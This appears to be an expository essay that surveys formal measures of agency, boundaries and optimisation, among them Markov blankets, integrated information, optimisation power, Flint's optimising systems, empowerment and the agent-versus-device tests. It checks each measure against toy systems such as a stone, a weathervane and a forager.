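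The separation can fail even when the inside and outside never interact directly. Suppose a screen in a doorway shows a new coin toss every minute, and a guard inside and a visitor outside each write down the previous minute's result. Neither affects the other, but their notes always match. Because the current toss is independent of the previous one, the notes still share 1 bit of information given what the screen shows now. For this kind of reason, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) distinguishes the pattern of direct connections from statistical separation. According to the paper, the assumption that the first leads to the second comes from models without feedback loops, whereas living things have many feedback loops and are far from equilibrium.

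Perfect separation would also be too strict a requirement for real organisms. Andrew Critch therefore defines an approximate version in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay on the boundaries of living systems. He divides the world into four parts: the viscera V, which are the system's interior; the active boundary A, which the viscera mainly control; the passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls; and the environment E. In a person, these might be the internal organs, the muscles, the sense organs and everything else. Information can leak across the boundary in two directions:

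Infiltration = I(V′,A′; E | V,A,P)

Exfiltration = I(P′,E′; V | A,P,E)

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the system's own present state provides. Exfiltration is the information flow in the opposite direction, from the viscera to the passive boundary and environment. Critch takes the average or maximum of each over time, and the boundary is perfect if both infiltration and exfiltration are zero.

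The toy systems have no separate boundary variables, so we can start by treating all of S as viscera. Infiltration then equals I(E;S′|S), which is 0 for the stone, the imprint, the forager and the pebble, and 1 bit for the weathervane and the parity switch. Exfiltration is 0 for all six because none affects its environment. By these measures, the stone's boundary is therefore as good as the forager's.

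The weathervane can have a perfect boundary too. If we label its direction as the passive boundary, its infiltration is 0 because it has no viscera or active boundary for information to reach. A search for the lowest leakage would need to exclude such empty systems. Infiltration would also be 0 if the wind always blew from the same direction, even though the vane would still turn if the wind changed. Low leakage may therefore only mean that the environment didn't vary enough to reveal a leak.

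Critch also requires the boundary and viscera to carry out a decision-making process that maintains the whole arrangement. He defines a decision rule as any function from the present viscera and boundary to probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. A rule fits well if it keeps predicting the system accurately. The rule "stay as you are" fits the stone perfectly, so excluding the stone would require limits on which rules count as decisions. Critch describes living systems rather than agents, and he notes that living systems are often not very agentic.

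### Objections to blankets, and replies

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues, is the best-known critique and argues that work on the free energy principle confuses a tool for inference with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. A blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model contains a coin, a photograph of the coin and a photocopy of the photograph, then the photograph is a blanket between the other two. Leaving the photograph out of the model removes the blanket, although nothing in the world has changed.

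Blankets also surround things that aren't agents. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries. The definition of a blanket is disputed too. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show that several published definitions are not equivalent and give a counterexample to one of the theory's original results. They don't think this rules out the general ideas behind the theory.

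Movement is a problem here too. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski sets out an argument by Sam Eisenstat that begins with a network whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. A blanket in this network is a fixed set of variables, so it can surround an agent that stays still or follows a known path, but not one whose path depends on what it encounters. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions.

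John Wentworth replied that a blanket needn't be a set of variables from the original network. It could consist of quantities calculated from those variables, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is. Demski accepted that his argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption, but pointed out that such quantities may lack the causal relationships that let us call some of them inputs and others outputs. Under Wentworth's proposal, a moving agent could have a blanket, but the blanket would be much harder to find. More than 4 billion different yes-or-no quantities can be calculated from just five binary variables.

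Other defenders accept that blankets vary. Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that an organism's blanket is neither unique nor stationary, and that this fits a view of the mind as extending beyond the brain. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines an object's type by how its blanket behaves over time, so the type is specific to an environment. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) goes further and denies that organisms have stable blankets, since they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

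Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest adding features relevant to the boundary in question, such as self-production for biological boundaries. This seems the most promising reply, because a rock doesn't produce itself. But self-production would then distinguish the organism from the rock, and the Markov blanket would only help to locate both.

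### Integrated information in a minimal agent

A boundary might instead move as an agent interacts with its surroundings. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) tested this idea in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, using integrated information, written Φ. Φ roughly measures how much more a system's parts jointly constrain its past and future than they would if the system were cut in two, using the cut that makes the least difference. Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, draws a system's causal boundary around the set of elements with the highest Φ.

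The model has three units, a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E, and each is either +1 or −1. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor and the motor affects the environment. Each unit's next value is random, but the weighted sum h of its inputs makes one value more likely:

P(next value is +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h))

Aguilera and colleagues added a connection from the motor back to the sensor and varied its strength. When the connection was weak, the sensor, motor and environment together had a higher Φ than the sensor and motor alone, so the boundary included the environment. When it was strong, the sensor and motor alone had the higher Φ, but the environment hardly affected them. At a strength of around 1.1, the boundary shifted back and forth as the units changed state.

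Aguilera and colleagues propose that agency lies in this shifting. With ΔΦ as the sensor and motor's Φ minus the Φ of all three units, and angle brackets for averages over time, their measure is

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

A is 0 if ΔΦ is always positive or always negative, and 0.1 if ΔΦ alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. Barandiaran and colleagues first identify an individual and then ask whether it modulates its interaction with the environment. This measure combines the two steps, and nobody has to choose in advance which conditions the agent can change.

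To see whether useful behaviour requires a high A, Aguilera and colleagues evolved agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light had a 1/32 probability of switching squares at each step. They tried 36 strengths for the connections between agent and environment, and evolved a population of 100 agents over 5,000 generations for each. They then calculated A for the 20 best agents.

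Most of the best agents had an A of 0 at most strengths, but at a strength of around 1, most had a positive A. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task is possible but difficult there, so the agent has to filter out noise. Some agents also had a high A when the connections were much stronger and the task was easier. So agents can do the task about as well as evolution allows without any agency in this sense.

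They didn't compare the agents with non-agents. Three magnets with the same connections would have the same transition table and therefore the same A, whether or not anyone labeled one of them a sensor.

### Searching unlabelled data

Unsupervised agent discovery starts from recordings of many variables, with no labels to show which belong together, and uses Markov blankets to look for agents. The procedure has five steps:

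1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the remaining variables into clusters that share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε.
4. If the tests fail, reduce the number of clusters and repeat from step 2.
5. Label each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and treat all other variables as external.

The simulations used simple state machines as agents in a shared environment. The procedure quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, because they weren't independent enough to pass the blanket test separately. A larger ε might keep them separate, but it would also let weaker boundaries pass.

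The procedure also misclassified variables that rarely changed. A variable that is on in only one step out of 1,000 has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so it can't share more information than that with any other variable. An alarm response might be vital to an animal and still look irrelevant in the data. For the simulations, the state machines had to be altered to change state more often, which makes the successful classifications less impressive.

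The clustering merged agents that did exactly the same thing into a single agent. For example, two weathervanes in the same wind always point the same way and share 1 bit of information, so the clustering puts them together however far apart they are. This may be reasonable if we only care about behaviour, but it would give the wrong number of agents.

In any single run of the toy systems, the stone never changes, so the procedure discards it at the first step. It also discards the forager, because a forager with a perfect memory stays in the same state too. The weathervane and the parity switch remain. A more detailed model that included the forager's movements would avoid this problem, but the modeller would have to know to record them.

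### The cost of each search

The computation needed for all these searches grows quickly with the number of variables. The table gives rough counts for n binary variables. For complete local integration, n includes each variable once per time step, so five cells over two steps give n = 10.

| Search | What it has to check | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete local integration | Every division of every pattern in one trajectory | about 680,000 | about 470 trillion |
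| Critch's boundary | Every assignment of variables to V, A, P and E | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| Integrated information | Every split of every candidate system's parts, for one state | about 10 billion | about 10²⁰ |
| Unsupervised agent discovery | Every pair of variables, for the clustering alone | 45 | 190 |

The count for integrated information leaves out the further cuts of each whole system, so the full search requires more computation. The first three searches also require probabilities for the model's 2ⁿ joint states. Biehl considers his method infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

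Clustering takes much less computation because it compares only two variables at a time, although the blanket tests that follow need enough data to estimate the probabilities of joint states. Comparing pairs can also miss a connection. In the parity switch, no two of the lamp's present state, the cord and the lamp's next state share any information, so clustering has no basis for grouping them, even though their complete local integration is 1 bit.

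## Measures of how far a system steers its surroundings

Every measure so far concerns what a system keeps, such as its state, information or boundary. Agents also change the world around them, as when builders turn a pile of bricks into a house. Measures of steering compare where the world ends up with where it would probably have ended up otherwise. Most require a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline that defines "otherwise".

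### Optimisation power

The best-known measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The optimisation power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the baseline probability, meaning the probability without any steering. MacDermott and co-authors (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, give the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least this well is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the chance of doing as well without steering.

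For the toy forager, we can rank being alive above being dead and use the scrambled run as the baseline. Half of the scrambled foragers survive, so survival scores 1 bit. The pebble in its hollow also scores 1 bit if we rank staying above being gone.

This avoids two problems with measuring viability by entropy. A forager that always remembers the wrong site gets 0 bits, because it reaches the worst outcome. A forager with a perfect memory gets 1 bit whether the model has one dead state or 16.

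The score depends on the ranking and the baseline. The table assigns each toy system a goal and gives its average score under two baselines. One is the scrambled run, and the other treats all of the system's possible next states as equally likely.

| System | Goal | Scrambled baseline (bits) | Equal baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Keep the same face up | 0 | 1 |
| Weathervane | Point where the wind just came from | 0 | 1 |
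| Parity switch | Have the lamp on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imprint | Match the animal that made it | 1 | 1 |
| Forager | Be alive | 1 | 0.58 |
| Pebble in a hollow | Still be there | 1 | 0.58 |

With the equal baseline, the stone scores higher than the forager. The scrambled baseline corrects this, but the fossil footprint still scores the same as the forager, because a scrambled footprint matches the animal that made it only half the time. The transition table doesn't give either the footprint or the forager a goal, so we can't exclude the footprint for lacking one.

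The parity switch averages 0.5 bits although nothing is steering it, because its lamp is on half the time, which scores 1 bit, and off half the time, which scores 0. With many equally likely outcomes, chance alone averages about 1.44 bits, so a low positive score is not evidence of steering.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser is present, since the result would be surprising without one. A reader's comment on the essay points out an exception. If we know that any optimiser in some situation would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

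Yudkowsky also adds a condition, separate from the number, that talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict the final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. This condition would exclude the stone, but also the toy forager, because "it stays the same" already predicts everything the forager does.

The score also leaves out effort. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone can press one button to bring about the best possible world or another to get a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher.

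### Six requirements that leave little choice

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Suppose a forager would by default find 0, 3 or 4 berries with equal probability. One strategy always finds 3. Another finds 4 half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 2. The first has an optimisation power of 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79 bits, so the second scores higher even though it finds less food on average.

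An obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is. Their unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a measure shouldn't depend on either. MacDermott and co-authors tried setting the worst possible outcome's utility to zero and calculating the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For 4 berries this share is 4/7, which gives 0.81 bits.

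Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score for 4 berries to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the forager has changed. MacDermott and co-authors reject the measure because of this kind of sensitivity. They say such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but by their definition it moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original, which is higher in this example.

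Another proposal, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising description length. One action's advantage over another in bits then equals its advantage in utility. Doubling every utility doubles the advantage in bits, so the measure still depends on the unit of utility.

MacDermott and co-authors then set out formal requirements for a measure that depends on the baseline distribution p, the achieved distribution a and the utility function u:

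- Continuity: small changes in p, a or u change the score only slightly.
- Scale: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Shift: so does adding the same number to all of them.
- Zero: the score is 0 if a and p have the same expected utility.
- Monotonicity: a higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
- Linearity: if a coin toss decides between two achieved distributions, the score is the average of their scores.

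A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should tell us something that expected utility doesn't.

The first six leave very little room for that. By linearity, the score must be an average over outcomes of some function f(x). By monotonicity, f must rank every gamble in the same order as u does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that two functions can do this only if they differ in unit and zero point, so f(x) = k u(x) + c for some positive k. The zero requirement fixes c, and what remains is

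OP = k (E_a[u] − E_p[u])

Here E_a[u] is the expected utility achieved and E_p[u] is the expected utility under the baseline. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility, and the only choice left is its unit, k, which can depend on p and u.

This does not prove that all seven requirements conflict, since a clever choice of k might be interesting. For example, k could be 1 divided by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, provided the baseline leaves some uncertainty. The toy forager would then score 1 with a perfect memory, 0 with a useless one and −1 with one that is always wrong. These scores are sensible, but they are only the change in its survival probability multiplied by 2.

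The formal requirements also contradict each other if we allow total indifference, where every outcome is equally good and the score must be 0. If we start from any case with a positive score and shrink all the utilities towards zero, the scale requirement keeps the score the same however small they become. When the utilities reach zero, the score suddenly drops to 0, which violates continuity.

### Garrabrant's proposal

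Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up linearity. It starts from disturbance, meaning how far a distribution departs from the baseline regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would give a result at least as good as the one achieved:

OP = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_a[u]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking the minimum excludes disturbance that wasn't needed to achieve the result. Someone who knocks over furniture on the way to the fridge disturbs the room more but doesn't optimise more for getting food. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore a result as good as the baseline.

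The table compares the measures for a forager whose memory is right with probability q. The baseline is again the scrambled run.

| q | Change in survival probability | Average optimisation power (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

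Unlike optimisation power, Garrabrant's measure gives a useless memory a score of 0 and harmful information a negative score. But it gives the perfect memory an infinite score, because D(p‖p′) is infinite whenever an outcome is possible under p but impossible under p′. Here that outcome is death, which happens to half the scrambled foragers but to none with the perfect memory. Reversing the two distributions would give 1 bit instead.

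The measure is not linear when cases are mixed. If a coin toss decides whether the forager gets a useless memory or one that is right 90% of the time, the forager survives 70% of the time and scores 0.13 bits, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.37 bits. The measure therefore applies only to distributions, and we can't calculate it by scoring each outcome and averaging.

### The baseline problem

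All these calculations start with a baseline, and it isn't clear how to choose it. Suppose a local friend drives us to the airport through ten junctions, each with three ways to go, and only one route works. Our friend scores about 15.8 bits compared with a driver who turns at random, 0 compared with another local driver, and infinity compared with an empty car, which never arrives.

Random turning seems the most natural baseline here only because we already know that the friend makes the turns. Given everything we know, including that the driver is competent, we would predict that we will arrive. To construct the baseline, we have to ignore the driver's competence but keep the roads, the car and the traffic as they are. A general procedure for doing this would have to find the agent first. We can therefore use optimisation power to check a suspected agent, but it is much less useful for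 finding one in an unlabelled model.

The scrambled run partly avoids this circularity, because it requires a boundary between system and environment but doesn't require knowing that the system is an agent. However, scrambling at the start doesn't affect later sensing, so a dog that has to find water by smell does equally well in both runs and gets 0 bits.

We could instead remove the system. In the Game of Life, this might mean replacing its live cells with dead ones, but the toy transition tables have no state for an absent system. Removal can also give credit to the wrong things. *Defining optimization*, an overview of the problem, discusses the cap on a bottle of water, which greatly reduces the number of places the water can go. If a water molecule would be equally likely to be anywhere in a 1,024-litre box without the cap, then the cap scores 10 bits for keeping it in a 1-litre bottle.

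Another possible baseline is the system's own average performance across many starting states. This removes credit for changes that would have happened anyway, but also for reliability, because an agent that succeeds from every starting state never does better than its own average.

The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* include a dispute about whether the baseline describes the world or only someone's knowledge of it. One reader objects that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another replies that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, not how much it surprises an informed observer. A third argues that finding the right baseline is the whole problem. I think the third is closest to right. A transition model supplies probabilities that don't depend on anyone's ignorance, but it doesn't determine which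 starting distribution or altered rule to use for the comparison.

### Optimising systems

We can avoid choosing a baseline by asking whether the world recovers from disturbances. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much broader set, the basin, despite disturbances. The definition covers the whole physical system, so it doesn't require a boundary between the optimiser and what it optimises.

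A team of builders with their materials is one example of an optimising system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

Flint also gives the example of a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If we change the estimate to another value in the basin while the program is running, it still arrives at about 1.414. Outside the basin, with Flint's step size, the program reaches −1.414 if we change the estimate to −1, gets stuck if we change it to 0, and produces ever larger numbers if we change it to 100.

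To apply the definition to the toy systems, hold the environment fixed and knock each system out of its usual state:

| System | What happens after the disturbance |
|---|---|
| Stone | Stays on its new face |
| Weathervane | Points with the wind again at the next step |
| Parity switch | Stays in its new state, or keeps flipping if something keeps pulling the cord |
| Imprint | Keeps its new shape |
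| Forager | Dies |
| Pebble in a hollow | Washes away |

Only the weathervane recovers. The toy forager cannot correct its memory, though a more detailed forager could search for food again after losing track of it. The toy forager's clearest target is death, since it is dead in two of the six joint states of forager and environment, and two more lead to death at the next step.

### Robustness and retargetability

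*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives a formal version of Flint's idea. The candidate agent is a finite pattern p, and its environment is another pattern c, called a context. A mask marks which cells of the context to replace with the agent's cells, producing a combined starting state c(p). If P is the set of target states and C is a set of contexts, then

p is robust for P within C if every run from c(p), with c in C, reaches a state in P

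For example, an eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider and return to its original shape. Let P contain only the board that is empty except for the eater, and let C contain boards with a glider approaching the eater along a suitable path. Every run ends with the eater alone, so the eater is robust for P within C. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds.

The post compares an eater to a ball in a valley and counts both as optimising systems. It compares a block, a square of four live cells, to a bottle cap and counts neither. But a block can repair some damage. If we delete one of its cells, the empty space has exactly three live neighbours, so it comes back to life at the next step. The block therefore differs from the eater only in degree.

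The other half of the proposal is retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. For example, a glider gun keeps firing gliders in one direction, and rotating the gun can send them into any of the four quarters of the board.

Robustness and retargetability can conflict. Some Game of Life patterns work as computers, and changing the input on such a pattern's tape gives it a new target. A context that changes the input can therefore divert the pattern from its old target.

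The definitions still need a measure of size for basins, targets and changes. The post suggests several, including the number of states and the length of the shortest description, but doesn't settle on one. Without limits on these sizes, every pattern meets the definitions. In every context, any pattern has already reached the target "a board that contains this pattern" at the start. Any finite pattern can also survive the addition of a lone live cell far away, because the cell dies at the next step.

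### When every attractor counts

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that all nearby states move towards. Flint's optimising systems are systems with attractors, so they include a ball rolling into a valley. This looks like a serious false positive if we want the definition to find agents.

*Defining optimization* accepts the result: it counts attractors as optimisers and treats agents as a more interesting class within them. This seems reasonable as a definition of optimisation, but finding agents still requires a way to grade attractors.

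Size alone doesn't give a useful grade. If the grade is the logarithm of the basin's size divided by the target's size, the toy weathervane in a steady wind gets 1 bit, because it goes from four possible joint states to two. A ball in a valley with 1,024 possible positions and one lowest point gets 10 bits, and it gets more if the valley is wider or its position is measured more finely. *Order-theoretic optimization* similarly notes that an ordering can show whether a trajectory is moving upwards, but comparing the strength of two trajectories usually requires more structure, such as a probability measure.

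Retargetability separates the cases better. We would have to reshape the valley to send the ball to a different place, whereas a small change to a robot's memory can make it put a vase somewhere else. A tree lies in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells. But a thermostat, which recovers from disturbances and is easy to retarget with a dial, does better than the tree on both criteria.

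We could also require an agent to reach its target in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is a good description of what learning lets animals do. This requirement excludes the toy forager, whose memory is right only because of its starting state. The weathervane passes, though only on a small scale, because it lines up with either wind.

### Empowerment

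Empowerment measures how much a system could affect what it later observes, without asking whether the result is good. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. With A for the action and O′ for the next observation,

Empowerment = max I(A;O′), over all probability distributions of A

Empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to observations. In communication theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

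If moving a lever up turns a lamp on and moving it down turns the lamp off, the two positions have different results, so empowerment is 1 bit. If faulty wiring makes the lamp follow the lever only 90% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

The score is 1 bit whether a person moves the lever to read, a coin toss decides its position, or nobody ever touches it. This is because the formula covers every possible way of choosing the action, regardless of how the action is actually chosen. It therefore measures an opportunity for control, not whether the system uses it.

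Empowerment, like bi-predictability, requires the modeller to choose in advance which variables count as actions. If we call the stone's present face its action and its next face the observation, the stone has 1 bit of empowerment. The weathervane has 0 bits if its direction is the action and 1 bit if the wind is the action.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, used empowerment to grade agency in a simulated T-maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which side has cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the other side gives a shock. An agent that enters either side cannot leave, so it keeps making the same observation whatever it does next.

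| Stage | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment (bits) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | Intermediate agency |
| In either trap | 1 | 0 | Low agency |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | about 1.585 | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as one action because the agent expects a 50% chance of cheese from either. After the cue, it knows which side has the cheese, so all three actions have different expected results. In this maze, the cue provides 1 bit of information and raises empowerment by about 0.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues use this result to support their hypothesis that exploration increases empowerment.

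The rise depends on using the agent's beliefs. In any particular maze, the cheese is already on one side before the agent moves, so someone who knew the complete state would calculate three different results, or 1.585 bits, both at the start and after the cue. The agent learns from the cue what its actions will do, but the cue doesn't change their effects. Wilson and colleagues distinguish subjective from objective empowerment and say that the two coincide here, which is true only if the objective calculation also averages over the two possible locations of the cheese.

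The same agent also passes through the grades during a single task, with intermediate agency at the start, high agency after the cue and low agency once it has reached the cheese. Empowerment is therefore a better measure of the agent's current situation than of what kind of system it is.

Measuring empowerment from the agent's actual choices takes its goal into account, which potential empowerment does not, but penalises the agent for pursuing that goal consistently. Wilson and colleagues use Polani's example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball in many directions but has only one option if he wants to score. They call the control that remains after taking preferences into account actual empowerment. For an agent that wants cheese, it is always 0, because the agent always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

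The result changes again if the model records more observations. A standard version of the maze records the agent's position, the reward and the context, which gives 24 possible observations. Left and right then lead to different observations because the agent can see where it is, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. If we count only whether the agent receives cheese, a shock or nothing, the values are again 1 bit at the start and 1.585 bits after the cue. But the measure then depends on a list of preferences, which empowerment had seemed to avoid.

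Wilson and colleagues propose using the grades to decide how to govern AI systems. They argue that only external constraints work on agents with zero empowerment, while highly empowered agents require controls that influence their preferences. In the maze, however, an agent's grade changes while its design and preferences stay the same. It moves into the highest grade when it looks at the cue and into the lowest when it reaches the cheese.

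## Tests of whether a goal explains the behaviour

A dropped stone reaches the ground as reliably as a homing pigeon reaches its loft, so reaching a target doesn't show that something was aiming at it. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can predict a system from its physical make-up, which he calls the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. He argues that we may treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. Several formal tests build on this idea.

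### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the two stances into two sets of models. A device model is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent model is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually makes the best move for reaching it. If an observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

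P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent models together assign to the observed moves, with each model weighted by its prior probability. M_d is defined the same way for the device models.

Suppose an animal makes ten moves, each to the left or right, and we compare three models of it:

| Model | Probability of each observed move | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|
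| Agent seeking food | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Simple reflex | 0.95 | 0.599 |

The behaviour is about 357 times as likely under the agent model as under the coin model. However, it is only about 0.58 times as likely under the agent model as under the reflex model. With equal priors, the probability that the animal is an agent is 99.7% if the coin is the only alternative and 37% if the reflex is.

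The choice of priors can reverse this result. If the coin and the reflex each get half of the device side's weight, M_d is 0.30 and the probability of an agent rises to 54%. With eight more devices that predict no better than the coin, and equal weights for all ten, the probability rises to 85%. It rises because the observer has spread the device side's weight over many bad models, even though the reflex still predicts the moves better than the agent model does.

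Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weighting models by simplicity, so that a device whose description takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. This fits Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. "It wants to win at Go" is a shorter description of AlphaGo than its policy network, which is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent with a goal. The toy weathervane is similar, because "copy the wind" and "try to line up with the wind" both predict it perfectly.

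Favouring simpler descriptions limits how strong the evidence for agency can be, because a program that plans how to reach goals is also a device. If that program is c bits long, any agent can be redescribed as a device with c extra bits, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computation time. Because this penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent models, everything may then look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

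Their experiments used a simpler set of models, in which a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. As an agent, it wants one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the device models and the agent models each assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

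| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

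A difference of 1 between the scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The agent that changed its goal was identified as an agent only because the observer allowed for such changes. Otherwise, the agent explanation would have scored 92.1, worse than the alternative.

The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two options. Orseau and colleagues report a 92% probability that it is a device, but a model that gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either the device models or the agent models. The 92% therefore means only that the device models fit the walk less badly than the agent models did. The result for the wall-follower also depends on which goals were listed. Avoiding walls was not among them, so the agent models could not describe its behaviour well.

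*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. When a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The test is also based only on what a system actually does, so it can't exclude a lucky accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't behave any differently if the pipe were wider.

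### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Orseau and colleagues look only at inputs and outputs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead start from a system's internal states and check whether we can consistently interpret them as beliefs. Their systems are Moore machines, which receive an input, update an internal state m and produce an output ω(m) that depends only on that state.

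A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the solver sees only clues about a hidden state h. The solver's actions can change h and earn rewards. An interpretation of a machine consists of a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns each of the machine's internal states a probability distribution over h. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions.

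The first is that the machine updates its beliefs correctly. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

ψ(h′|m′) = Σ_h κ(h′,i|h,a) ψ(h|m) / Σ_h,h″ κ(h″,i|h,a) ψ(h|m)

Here a is the machine's action, and κ is the POMDP's probability for the next hidden state and input. The second condition is that the machine acts optimally on its beliefs. If π* is the best policy for the POMDP, then

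ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The toy weathervane meets both conditions. Let the hidden state be the wind's direction, the input reveal it exactly, and the reward be 1 for pointing in that direction and 0 otherwise. We can then interpret "pointing west" as certainty that the wind is in the west. When the wind changes, Bayes' rule requires certainty about the new direction, which is how we interpret the vane's new position. Pointing there is also the optimal action.

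The same construction works for any machine that follows a deterministic rule. We take the hidden state to be an imaginary copy of the machine's state that changes by the same rule. We interpret each internal state as certainty that the copy is in the same state, and give a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine would produce in that state. The beliefs then update correctly and every action is optimal. All six toy systems are deterministic if we treat the environment as the input and the system's state as the output, so all of them, including the stone, have consistent interpretations.

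Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent, and they don't claim that the interpretation has to be unique or natural. They require the agent's beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the hidden states and rewards needn't exist outside the interpretation. This is useful for describing an agent that is wrong about the world. It also means that the existence of an interpretation can't separate agents from non-agents unless we penalise contrived interpretations, much as Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated models.

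The account also requires exact Bayesian updating. If a bird updates its beliefs about food only roughly, the natural interpretation of its memory as those beliefs fails. Later work in the same programme drops internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) covers how to attribute goals and beliefs to random processes, and its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's outward behaviour.

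### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a graded measure that compares predictions based on a goal with uniformly random guesses.

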